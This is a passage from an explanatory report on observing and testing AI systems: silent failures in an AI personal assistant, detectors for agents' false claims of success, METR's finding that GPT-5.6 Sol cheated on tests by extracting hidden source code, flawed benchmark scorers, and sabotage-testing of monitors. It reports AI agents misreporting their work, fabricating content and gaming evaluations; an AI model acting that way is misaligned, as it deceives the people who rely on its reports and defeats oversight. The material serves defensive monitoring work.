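The researchers also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the work record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether the report contained unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. One of the detector's false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The detector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, while the human annotators accepted that the command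 had created it.

The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. The reports also came from public projects whose developers chose to share their sessions, so the 37% isn't an estimate of how often agents misreport in companies.

### Eight weeks of silent failures

Wu's first study of the personal assistant, from June 2026, describes such problems from the viewpoint of someone who depends on a system every day. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers and sends its results by chat. Wu sorted the 22 incidents, dated 9 April to 2 June, by how the error escaped notice.

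| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the live environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events within other incidents | An older command shell on the Mac disabled a watchdog's own alarm |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program read model output by line number, so one missing line shifted every later field |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A used-up quota stopped the evening digest, but the alert contained only "Bad Gateway" |
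| Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | An error page became a news analysis |
| Missed operating steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | The team built, tested and deployed a daily job but never scheduled it |

In the shortest case, a 13-hour silence, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in a file whose name had a special meaning to the surrounding software. Any text in that file triggered an instruction for the model to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another program removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies even though each part worked as designed.

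The longest case, a failed backup to an external drive, lasted 60 days. The Mac's privacy controls blocked the scheduled job from the drive and also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing. The system recorded that empty output as normal. The operators ruled out six other explanations before they found the cause in the Mac's own log. Wu elsewhere calls the same 60 days an investigation, so the operators evidently knew about the fault for some of that time, and the failure may not have been silent throughout.

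Wu found that how long a fault went unreported depended on how far it was from any observer, not on how complicated the code was. The faults that went unreported longest were between parts that each worked, such as a list of planned jobs and the schedule that started them.

#### Who noticed, and what the audits caught

A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70% of the failures. The first clue was often a remark such as "this digest looks shallow". Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more failures this way than the automated checks did.

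The 70% is a rough figure from one unusually attentive operator. Unit tests found almost none of the failures, but Wu acknowledges that this is partly true by definition, because a fault that a test catches before release never becomes a silent incident.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the system's daily audit, a large set of automated checks, could have done about them.

| Question | Incidents |
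|---|---|
| Could the audit, as it stood beforehand, have caught the failure? | 0 of 15 |
| Could it have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Do the checks added afterwards block at least half of the same kind of failure? | 13 of 15 (87%) |

In 12 of the 15 cases, the audit missed the failure because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. Wu concludes that audits prevent old failures from returning but don't predict new ones.

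The second half of that conclusion needs the same caution as the figure for unit tests. An audit that caught a failure promptly would have kept it out of the collection, so a score near zero was likely from the start. The 87% is the operators' judgement of their own checks, though the later record gives it some support. An error that they had repaired in one place came back in eight others two days later. After they turned a lesson into an automatic scan of the whole codebase, they recorded no recurrence during the study. New forms of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate.

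The study covers only one system, and the people who ran the assistant classified the incidents themselves, with no independent check. An AI model, Claude, helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The collection also leaves out any failure that nobody had noticed by the end of the study, so some failures may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days.

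### How an error page became a platform crisis

Four of Wu's incidents are what Wu calls "fail-plausible" failures, in which a system turns an internal error into fluent, believable but false content. Like a gray failure, a fail-plausible failure gives the observer no warning, but it also misleads the user.

The clearest example began in a nightly job that looks for connections among about 290 notes:

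1. A malformed character in text from a website interrupted the program while it was writing a request to a language model.
2. The model's server received an incomplete request and returned error 400, the standard code for a bad request.
3. The program printed the error to the channel that it also used for results.
4. The next program stored everything from that channel as results, so the stored notes filled up with error messages.
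5. A second language model, with instructions to find patterns in the notes, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

After the second step, no program detected an error in the step it handled. The digest would have passed checks for delivery, grammar and length. To catch the fabrication, an observer needed either the original notes or some knowledge of Hugging Face.

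Wu distinguishes between the event that starts a failure, the design flaw that spreads it, and the gap that hides it. Removing the malformed character would have addressed only the starting event. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate channel, which required changing one command and would stop any future error from entering the notes in the same way.

The other three incidents were similar. In the first, a system alert remained in the chat history, and when the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told him to change a security setting on his computer. In the second, the model saw a list of research papers close to the user's interests and falsely announced that his project had released a new version. In the third, a model call failed, and a simple fallback program assembled leftover headings into a weekly review and recorded that a model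 had written it.

Wu's team also added instructions against fabrication to every job that calls a model. In one job, the phrasing they targeted, such as claims that one thing must follow from another, became 53 to 92% less common. That measurement only counts wording, so it can't show how many of the remaining claims were true.

### Confidence, self-review and stated reasoning

An agent's assessment of its own work is a derived signal, but it can be informative. *CodeActionBench* (2026) measured how informative it was for agents that write code to control a robot. Each agent had to use camera images, sensor readings and the results of its code to judge whether it had completed the task, without access to the program that checked the outcome. Each agent made 75 attempts.

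| System | Attempts that succeeded | Successes correctly reported | Failures correctly reported | Attempts with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 55 | 54 of 55 | 14 of 20 | 3 |
| Opus, reference setup | 37 | 36 of 37 | 14 of 38 | 12 |
| Opus, Claude Code setup | 34 | 30 of 34 | 12 of 41 | 21 |

The agents recognized success much better than failure, but their reports were still informative. The reference Opus system succeeded in 49% of attempts and made 13 wrong reports. Even if all 13 were false claims of success, 36 of its 49 success claims (73%) were right. Its failure reports were more reliable, with at least 14 of 15 correct. An operator could reasonably act on a reported failure immediately and save outside checks for claimed successes.

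Attempts with no report need separate treatment, because the agent may have run out of time before reporting. Agents can also complete a task without noticing. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Other agents reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may have used the report just to end the episode, in which case it carries no information about the task.

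An agent's confident wording is a poor guide to its success for a reader who takes it at face value. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents in the customer-service runs had completed their tasks. The judges rated tasks as more complete when the agent's closing message was confident than when it admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. The best AUROC was 0.64, even though some judges received the full task specification. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones might do better.

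A much simpler program, which Advani trained to recognize word patterns in false claims, had an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Reviewing the 10% of runs that this program rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge and 10% for runs picked at random. The agents' own words therefore contained evidence of failure that the judges used poorly. However, half of the program's alarms were false, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The program can help an operator choose which refunds to look up, but the operator still needs the payment record to decide each case.

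**Stated reasoning**, the text that some models write before acting, can help explain an error, but it can also support a wrong conclusion. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, made the most false claims in Advani's study, and 79% of its failures ended in a claim of success. In those runs, its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Smyth and colleagues also cite findings that stated reasoning can leave out what drove a model's answer.

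The agent's reasoning can help the shop locate a fault. If the agent wrote "the refund call succeeded, so I can tell the customer" but the payment record contains no refund, this suggests that the agent misread the tool's reply. The reasoning can't replace the payment record, because the agent would reason the same way after a refund that went through.

### The scorer needs an observer too

An evaluation's automatic scorer is a monitor, and it can count a run as a success for the wrong reason. In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which counting such runs as successes greatly changed the result.

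METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

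| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 8 properly, passes 6 by cheating and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon would therefore appear shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

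Long tasks are also scarce. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

None of the three rules shows what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model would have failed an honest attempt, and counting it as a success assumes the opposite. Discarding it assumes the tasks on which the model cheated were no harder or easier for it than others of the same length. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

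METR's independence was also limited, because its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval of the post. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The shop could have the same problem if it scored its assistant by the share of complaints that end with a refund in the ledger, because refunding everyone would get a perfect score. A random audit like the one for the filter, applied to cases the scorer passed, would reveal refunds the policy doesn't allow.

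## Testing the observer

Suppose the shop sets up an alarm for a stale search index, and the alarm doesn't go off for a year. Either the index has stayed fresh or the alarm doesn't work, and the shop can't tell which from the silence alone.

Suppose the shop starts out 90% confident that the alarm works and expects the index to go stale about once a year. A working alarm has a 97% chance of staying quiet for twelve days, so twelve quiet days barely change the initial 10% chance that the alarm is broken. After one quiet year that chance is 23%, and after three it is 69%. A long silence should make the shop more suspicious, although operators often find it reassuring.

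### Breaking things on purpose

To find out whether an observer works, a sabotage test is much faster than waiting for a real failure. Staff deliberately break the component or the detector and see whether the check catches the fault. For the stale-index alarm, they could copy the search index, change a policy without updating the copy, point a test retriever at the copy, and see whether the alarm goes off.

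| Component | Detector | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | On | Alarm | The detector can't recognize this failure, or its alarm reaches nobody |
| Broken | Off | Silence | Another detector also catches this failure, or the off switch doesn't work |
| Intact | On | Silence | The detector raises false alarms |

An alarm that always rings would pass the first part but fail the third, and one that never rings would pass the third but fail the first. The second part removes the detector to show that this detector, and not another, raised the alarm in the first part.

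Wu treats a rule as dead code if the system still catches the failure without it. This criterion is too strict when detectors overlap, as the shop's two harmful-content filters do.

A sabotage test also revealed that 67 of the 827 automated checks in Wu's assistant had been running an empty piece of code for months, because the program that ran them looked for their instructions under the wrong name. An empty check can't fail, so all 67 passed. Wu reports that the operators found them only when they planted a violation for a new check and nothing happened. Some other checks searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

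Sabotage testing resembles two older methods, mutation testing and chaos engineering. Mutation testing puts bugs into a program to see whether its tests catch them, much as a sabotage test checks a monitor. Chaos engineering injects faults into a running system, for example by shutting down a server, to see whether the system copes. Wu describes sabotage as chaos engineering applied to the guards. But unlike a chaos experiment, which goes well if users notice nothing, a sabotage test goes well if somebody notices the fault.

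### An automated reader

Wu's second study, from October 2026, describes an attempt to automate the reading that had uncovered about 70% of the assistant's silent failures. It targeted fail-plausible failures, such as the invented "Hugging Face platform crisis". Every morning, the observer reads the assistant's output in two stages.

The first stage applies five fixed rules, each based on a past incident. They look for:

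- error codes or alert text in something written for the user
- words such as "proven" attached to a blog or social-media source
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications
- claims that two ideas from different fields are essentially the same, with no label for the strength of the evidence
- hollow structure, such as headings with nothing under them or the same filler three times.

If a rule fires, a language model judges whether the sources support the text's claims, whether the text answers a question nobody asked, whether it treats a system error as news, and whether it has the shape of a report but no content. The model has to quote its evidence. A program then searches the text for each quotation and discards any it can't find. If none are left, the verdict becomes "clean".

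The quotation rule blocks invented evidence, but an accurate quotation can still support a wrong accusation. Early on, the observer read only the first 2,000 characters of a document. This sample ended in the middle of a word, so the observer reported that the document was cut off. Quoting the partial word would have satisfied the rule because it did appear in the sample. Wu therefore also tells the judge when it is reading only a sample.

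Three of the five rules use the same code that the assistant uses to rate its sources and avoid fabrication. Sharing the code keeps these rules consistent with the assistant, but an error in it would cause errors in both the assistant and its observer.

#### The offline results

Wu tested the fixed rules, without the judge, on 14 texts.

| Texts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Past failures of the kinds the rules target | 6 | 6 |
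| Sound texts | 4 | 0 |
| False texts of kinds that no rule targets | 4 | 0 |

For each of the six past failures, Wu also switched off the rule that should catch it, and each time the failure went undetected. The rules therefore work on the cases they were written for.

The other two results are weaker evidence than they seem. With no false alarms on four texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The zero for new kinds of failure is partly due to Wu choosing texts for which nobody had designed a rule, such as an invented conference acceptance.

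Wu hopes that the judge will do better on new kinds of failure. But by default the judge gets only texts that the fixed rules have flagged, so it would never see the invented conference acceptance. To test whether it can catch new failures, Wu would have to give it some unflagged texts, perhaps a random sample, and pay for the extra model calls.

An observer that reads finished text would miss most of the assistant's silent failures, even if it read perfectly. Wu labeled 24 past incidents by whether such an observer could have caught them: yes for 3, partly for 5 and no for 16. For instance, a job that never ran leaves no text to read. As in the first study, nobody outside the project checked these labels.

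### Shadow mode and rules fixed in advance

A monitor in shadow mode runs on live data, but its verdicts trigger no action. Wu's observer raised a false alarm on its first live run because its rule against repeated filler flagged about ten sources that legitimately repeat the same star rating. The false alarm would have recurred every day, but Wu fixed the rule that same day. The observer then ran in shadow mode for 26 days without an alarm.

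The people who would decide whether to trust the observer had also built it, and they wanted it to succeed. Before looking at the shadow data, they therefore wrote down three conditions for switching it to enforcing mode, in which its verdicts lower quality scores and alert a person:

1. No recurring false alarm remains unfixed.
2. The observer has made at least one confirmed detection, or has raised no alarms at all.
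3. A day without alarms costs almost no model calls.

The observer met all three, but an observer that had stopped working would have met them too. Wu argues that a silent detector adds no noise and that the wait for a real failure could be indefinite. That is reasonable, but it leaves the offline tests as the only evidence that the observer could detect anything.

Wu also set rules for analysing the enforcing period, including which days to count and how to tell a true alarm from a false one. If a person found a failure first, that would count as a miss for the observer. Wu promised to report a quiet period as an absence of evidence. According to the paper's abstract, Wu set these rules before enforcing mode began, but the text dates them to 31 July, five days after the first enforcing day. Nobody outside the project reviewed them. The timing probably made little difference, since the period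 produced no alarms.

Of the 14 planned days, 12 yielded usable records. The observer raised no alarms on those days, so its precision is 0/0. Wu reports it as undefined and explicitly does not claim 100%.

The days without an alarm let the operators estimate an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. After 12 such days, they could be 95% confident that the observer would raise a false alarm on fewer than 22% of days. By 5 October Wu had counted another 56 daily records without an alarm, which lowers the limit to about 4%. Neither figure measures the observer's ability to detect a live failure.

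The observer missed at least one failure during the longer period. On 18 August, Wu noticed two false source ratings in a nightly summary. The model had made up one rating and had given a social-media source a better rating than it deserved. None of the five rules could have caught either error, so a lack of alerts did not always mean that the model was working correctly. Wu added a sixth rule that day.

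### Ten failures in the observer

By the end of the study, the observer had produced ten silent failures of its own. Two were described earlier: it ran for five days without its usual filtering because it couldn't find a registry file, and its list of failure codes was outdated. The table lists the other eight.

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| The observer mistook the end of its sample for the end of a document | It accused a sound document of being cut off |
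| Preview runs saved their results | Trial scores mixed with real ones |
| Automated tests wrote to the live score history | Made-up failures entered it about three times a day for some two months |
| The start-up program never loaded the file with the mode setting | The observer would have stayed in shadow mode after the switch |
| Verdicts arrived after the program had already written its scoring instructions | Reports claimed an effect on scores, but the scores didn't change |
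| The display confused two kinds of confidence | A judge 90% sure that a text was fine would have appeared 90% sure that it was false |
| The program ignored errors while saving its report | On a day with no report, the status would still have been "ok" |
| A check for repeated links ignored when the filter against them was installed and repaired | It twice accused a working filter of failing |

People found these faults by auditing the code, tracing data and reading the observer's reports sceptically. Wu notes that the observer caught none of the ten in ordinary operation. The operators found the missing mode setting and the polluted score history because they checked that the switch was connected before using it.

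The offline tests covered only the fixed rules, so they couldn't have revealed the missing setting or the unchanged scores. A sabotage test has to cover the whole path from the input to the message. If Wu had planted a false text in the live job and checked whether the score fell and a message arrived, both faults should have been obvious.

Wu's draft list of failures had eight entries. Comparing it with the record of code changes turned up two more, and an eleventh came to light in September, after the study had closed.

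### How long a dead alarm stays hidden

Safety engineers face the same problem with standby equipment, such as a shutdown valve that stays open for years but must close in an emergency. The valve can seize without anyone noticing, so staff test it regularly.

Suppose a device fails at an average rate of λ per year, and staff test it every T years and repair any fault they find. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λT. A failure happens on average halfway through the interval, so the device then stays broken for the remaining half. The average probability that it is broken when somebody needs it is therefore:

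average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT × 1/2 = λT/2

If λ is 0.02 a year and staff test once a year, the probability is 0.01, so the device fails in about one emergency in 100. The approximation works when λT is small. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) describes this probability as the share of time the device is unavailable, and applies it to equipment needed no more than once a year.

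The formula assumes a perfect test. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, defines this as a test under the same conditions as a real emergency, which reveals every hidden failure and causes no new ones, followed by a repair that leaves the device as good as new. Real tests often fall short of this standard. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, points out that testing some components would destroy them, and that staff can't test others in the usual way while the plant is running.

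Rausand and Lundteigen handle this by splitting the failures into two groups. The test can reveal a share c of them. The rest stay hidden until a full overhaul every L years:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ c × λT/2 + (1 − c) × λL/2

If the yearly test covers 70% of failures and the others stay hidden for 10 years, the result is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.037, nearly four times the 0.01 for a perfect test. Valve Magazine (2017) gives 70% as typical coverage for a test that only confirms that a valve can move through its full range, and warns that coverage may be much lower if the valve also has to shut tightly.

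| Test | Share of failures covered | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 100% | 0.010 |
| Yearly | 70% | 0.037 |
| Monthly | 70% | 0.031 |
| Yearly | 90% | 0.019 |

Testing twelve times as often reduces the risk only a little, because 0.030 of the 0.037 comes from failures that the test can't detect. Raising the test's coverage from 70% to 90% nearly halves the risk.

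The shop's stale-index alarm is also a standby device. If staff send a monthly test message through the alert system, they learn that alerts reach the right phone, but not whether the alarm recognizes a stale index. The formula applies only loosely to software, because software tends to break when somebody changes it rather than at a steady rate. But the assumption that a test does no harm still matters, as the made-up failures in Wu's score history show.

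### A scorer that rejected correct answers

An automatic scorer can be wrong for years while thousands of people rely on it. SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark with 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of those tests.

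OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on one way of writing the solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description never asked for.
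- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

In one narrow case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In one wide case, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further progress.

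A model could still pass some of the flawed problems if it had seen the original solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An overly strict test can therefore give a higher score to a model that remembers the project than to a more skilled one.

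OpenAI had already tried to remove these flaws when it created the benchmark in 2024, by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. The flaws they missed probably became easier to spot once models could write correct solutions that the tests rejected.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

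Wrong acceptances are harder to find by studying failures because the scorer counts them as successes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the original scoring runs only the test files that the human developers changed for each bug. A solution that breaks something elsewhere can therefore pass.

Stricter tests can bring back the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed. Before reporting that result, the project's team found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 problems depended on details of the original solution, and had to revise or remove them. The accuracy of the 2,184 count therefore depends on the revised tests.

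A sabotage test for a scorer should therefore check whether it rejects correct answers and whether it accepts wrong ones. Staff can submit a correct answer written in an unusual way, an answer that is almost right, and no answer at all. *Veritas* (2026) reports a similar audit that included 146 tasks from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used to study false claims of success. In 33 tasks, the scorer accepted a near miss, although it rejected an agent that did nothing. In 24 more, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. Such a comparison can't distinguish an agent that rightly refused a request from one that never read it. Some of the runs that Advani counted as successes may therefore have been failures.

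### Planted faults and real ones

A detector that catches every planted fault may still miss real faults that nobody thought to plant. Mutation testing assumes that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will usually catch complicated ones too, which is called the coupling effect. If this assumption is false for some kind of planted fault, catching faults of that kind is only weak evidence that the detector will catch real ones.

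For ordinary software, the evidence mostly supports the assumption. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite several studies, including one at Google, that found a strong link between catching planted faults and catching real ones. However, *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) mentions a study of methods for deciding which tests to run first, which concluded that planted faults may be a poor substitute for real ones.

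Ahmed and colleagues compared planted faults with real bugs in neural networks. They planted some faults before training, for instance by mislabelling data, and others by altering a trained network. Training involves chance, so they trained each version several times. They then compared which test inputs exposed the planted faults and which exposed real bugs from public collections. The faults planted before training resembled the real bugs more closely, but they take much longer to plant because each one requires training the network again. An earlier study they cite found that altering a trained network takes about 150 times less time.

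A planted fault can also be too small. Wu's operators wrote a test for a step that shortens long inputs, but their test input already fit, so the step did not change it and the test passed. Breaking one part at a time also would not have recreated the longest silences in Wu's first study, because those came from faults between parts that each worked.

The mix of planted faults affects the result as well. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate a test's overall coverage by weighting each kind of failure by how common it is, and the shop can do the same for a detector. Suppose the retriever's monitor catches all 10 planted crashes but only 3 of 10 planted stale pages. Its detection rate on planted faults is 65%. If four in five real failures are stale pages, its detection rate in use is:

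0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%

The shop could take these shares from its record of past incidents, and replay those incidents as planted faults. But the record contains only failures somebody noticed, so it probably has too many crashes and too few stale pages.

### Who observes the observer

An observer can also fail, which suggests that it needs its own observer, and so on without end. A watchdog in Wu's assistant once failed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

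One way to end the chain of checks is to make each one simpler than the one before. An observer has to understand a nightly summary to judge it, but a second program can tell whether that observer ran just by looking at the time on a file. Wu's operators did this for the watchdog, which now updates a file that an independent job checks. The file can't show whether the watchdog's verdicts are right. Wu also acknowledges that the content observer and its own watchdog both fail when their host does.

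Limiting the damage that a wrong observer can do also helps. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a way to do this for software written by AI agents. A separate agent checks the program but may not repair it. If it reports a fault, it has to supply an example that anyone can reproduce, which makes a false report easy to refute. A person then decides whether to release the program.

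Sion and April tested part of this idea with 46 planted faults. A checking agent that started fresh, without seeing the first agent's work, detected more of them than the first agent's own tests, though it occasionally expected the wrong result. A checking agent from another company didn't detect more. Their safeguards do little about an agent that wrongly stays silent, because silence leaves no example to examine.

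A sabotage test covers that case without another observer, because the person who plants the fault already knows the right answer. If an employee of the shop plants an outdated returns policy on Monday morning and has received no alarm by the evening, she knows that something between the search index and her phone has failed.

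## Choosing, scheduling and reporting observers

Before the shop can test an alarm by planting an outdated returns policy, it has to decide what the alarm will monitor. An operator can make that decision in seven steps, shown here for the document retriever.

1. Name the intended effect. The model should have the passage that answers the customer's question, in its current version, and should not also receive a withdrawn one.
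2. Find where the effect first appears outside the component. Here it is the text that reaches the model. The customer's reaction comes later and has many other causes.
3. List what the candidate observer shares with the component. A monitor that looks up the current policy in the search index shares the stale index. One that reads the file in which staff edit the policy does not.
4. Choose the standard of success. The retrieved wording has to match the staff's file within an hour of any change.
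5. Plant a failure and see whether the alert reaches somebody's phone.
6. Set the schedule, based on how much harm a day of failure does and how often one check catches it.
7. Name who responds, and what that person may do without asking. For example, she could make the assistant link to the policy page instead of answering questions about returns.

The operator may have to choose between early evidence and conclusive evidence. For refunds, the shop can use the payment company's first record to find faults quickly, then check the refund's status a month later to confirm that it went through.

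### Observers for the whole assistant

| Component | Misleading signal | Observer | Test of the observer | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document retriever | 99.5% of searches succeed | Questions about recently changed policies, with answers from the staff's own file | Point a test retriever at an old copy of the index | Daily, and after every policy change |
| Harmful-content filter | A steady number of blocked messages | People who read random samples of passed and blocked messages without seeing the verdict | Mix known harmful messages into their samples | Monthly, plus a few test messages every day |
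| Long-term memory | A growing number of stored notes | A test customer who mentions a fact in one chat and needs it in a later one | Delete the note between the two chats | Weekly, with some gaps of several months |
| Refund tool | Success codes | A program that matches order records and refund policy against the payment company's statement | In a copy of the statement, remove one refund and change the amount of another | Nightly, following each refund for about a month |
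| Language model | "Your refund is on its way" | A program that looks up each promised refund in the payment records | Add a promise with no refund behind it to a test transcript | Nightly |
| The alerts themselves | No alerts | An outside service that alerts staff when the nightly job fails to check in | Stop the nightly job | Daily check-in, monthly test |

The filter has two observers because testing it with a handful of known threats each day will quickly reveal whether it has crashed or now passes everything, while the monthly reading covers harm that nobody thought to test for.

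### How often to check

A participant in one of Rao and colleagues' workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They list the right frequency of monitoring as an open question, but part of the answer can be calculated.

Suppose a component breaks and stays broken, and the operator checks it every T days. Each check catches the failure with probability p, whatever the earlier checks found. The failure starts at a random moment, so the first check comes T/2 later on average. The operator needs 1/p checks on average, which adds (1/p − 1) further intervals:

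expected delay = T/2 + (1/p − 1) × T = T(1/p − 1/2)

A daily check with p = 0.25 therefore takes 1 × (4 − 0.5) = 3.5 days on average.

| Check | Chance of catching the failure each time | Average delay | Chance of missing it for 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 100% | 0.5 days | 0% |
| Daily | 25% | 3.5 days | 13% |
| Daily | 5% | 19.5 days | 70% |
| Weekly | 100% | 3.5 days | 0% |
| Weekly | 25% | 24.5 days | 75% |

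A daily check with a one-in-four chance of catching a failure each time it runs finds failures as quickly, on average, as a weekly check that catches every failure. Its delays vary more, though, and about one failure in eight will go undetected for more than a week.

The formula assumes that each day's check has an independent chance of catching a failure. If the retriever's monitor uses the same five questions every day and none of them concerns the outdated page, it will never find that page. A detection rate of 25% can mean that every failure has a one-in-four chance of being caught each day, or that the monitor catches a quarter of failures immediately and the rest never. In the second case, checking more often gains almost nothing. Drawing new questions each day gives the monitor another chance to catch the failures it missed.

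Short failures need a separate calculation. If search by meaning goes down for one hour, a daily probe has only a 1 in 24 chance of running during that hour. Evidence that arrives late, such as a returned refund, also delays detection.

The operator can balance the cost of checking against the cost of delay. If each check costs c, failures occur λ times a year, and each day of undetected failure costs h, then:

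yearly cost = 365c/T + λh × T(1/p − 1/2)

This is lowest when T = √(365c / (λh(1/p − 1/2))). Suppose a check costs 5 dollars and catches half of failures, the retriever goes stale four times a year, and each stale day costs 100 dollars. The best interval is then about 1.7 days, which costs about 2,100 dollars a year. Daily checks would cost about 2,400 dollars and weekly ones about 4,500. The shop's estimates of harm will be rough, but because of the square root, an estimate four times too high only halves the interval.

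Whatever the interval, the shop should also run the relevant checks after each change to the model, its instructions, the index or the policies.

### Cost, false alarms, privacy and side effects

The workshop participants said that cost might lead organizations to avoid monitoring, especially checks that need a person and checks on agents that work through long tasks. Some observers in the table are cheap because they compare records the shop already has. The filter audit is expensive, so the shop may have to accept a wider margin of error there.

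Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to ignore alarms. Suppose the shop runs 20 checks a day, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and has 12 real failures a year. It will get about 73 false alarms a year, so even if it catches all 12 failures, only about one alarm in seven will be real.

Rerunning a failed check before alerting anyone can reduce false alarms. If these have brief, unrelated causes, such as a slow network, requiring two failed runs in a row cuts the 73 to fewer than one. For a daily check that catches a lasting failure 90% of the time, the average delay rises only from 0.6 to 0.7 days. But a rerun won't prevent false alarms caused by a faulty rule. Wu's observer would have flagged the repeated star ratings on every run. Alerts that need no immediate action can go into a weekly list if someone is assigned to read it.

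Observers that read customers' messages can invade their privacy. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of activity can identify a person, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. The shop can limit the intrusion by choosing observers that need less customer data. The nightly refund comparison uses order numbers, amounts and dates rather than conversations, and a known-answer probe uses no customer data. The program that looks up promised refunds has to read real replies, but no person needs to see them. People have to read real messages for the filter audit, so the shop should hide account numbers from them and delete the samples afterwards.

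Probes on a live system can also cause harm. A made-up guarantee for the Orvane kettle could reach a real customer. A test refund moves real money unless the payment company offers a test account. If the assistant has a learner, repeated probes can teach it to favour the kind of question the shop uses for testing. Staff should therefore use invented products that no customer would ask about, mark all test records, keep them out of statistics and training data, and confirm afterwards that they are gone.

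### What practitioners told NIST

Much of this advice has no agreed standard behind it. NIST AI 800-4, published by Rao and colleagues in March 2026, is a survey of what experts find difficult about monitoring. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal officials, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people. (These figures add up to 216, but the publication also gives a total of over 250.) Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements and excerpts from the 87 papers by theme.

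The result was six categories of monitoring, shown here with examples for the shop.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do its answers match the current returns policy? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do searches finish in time on every server? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Do customers understand why it refused a refund? |
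| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a customer trick it into paying twice? |
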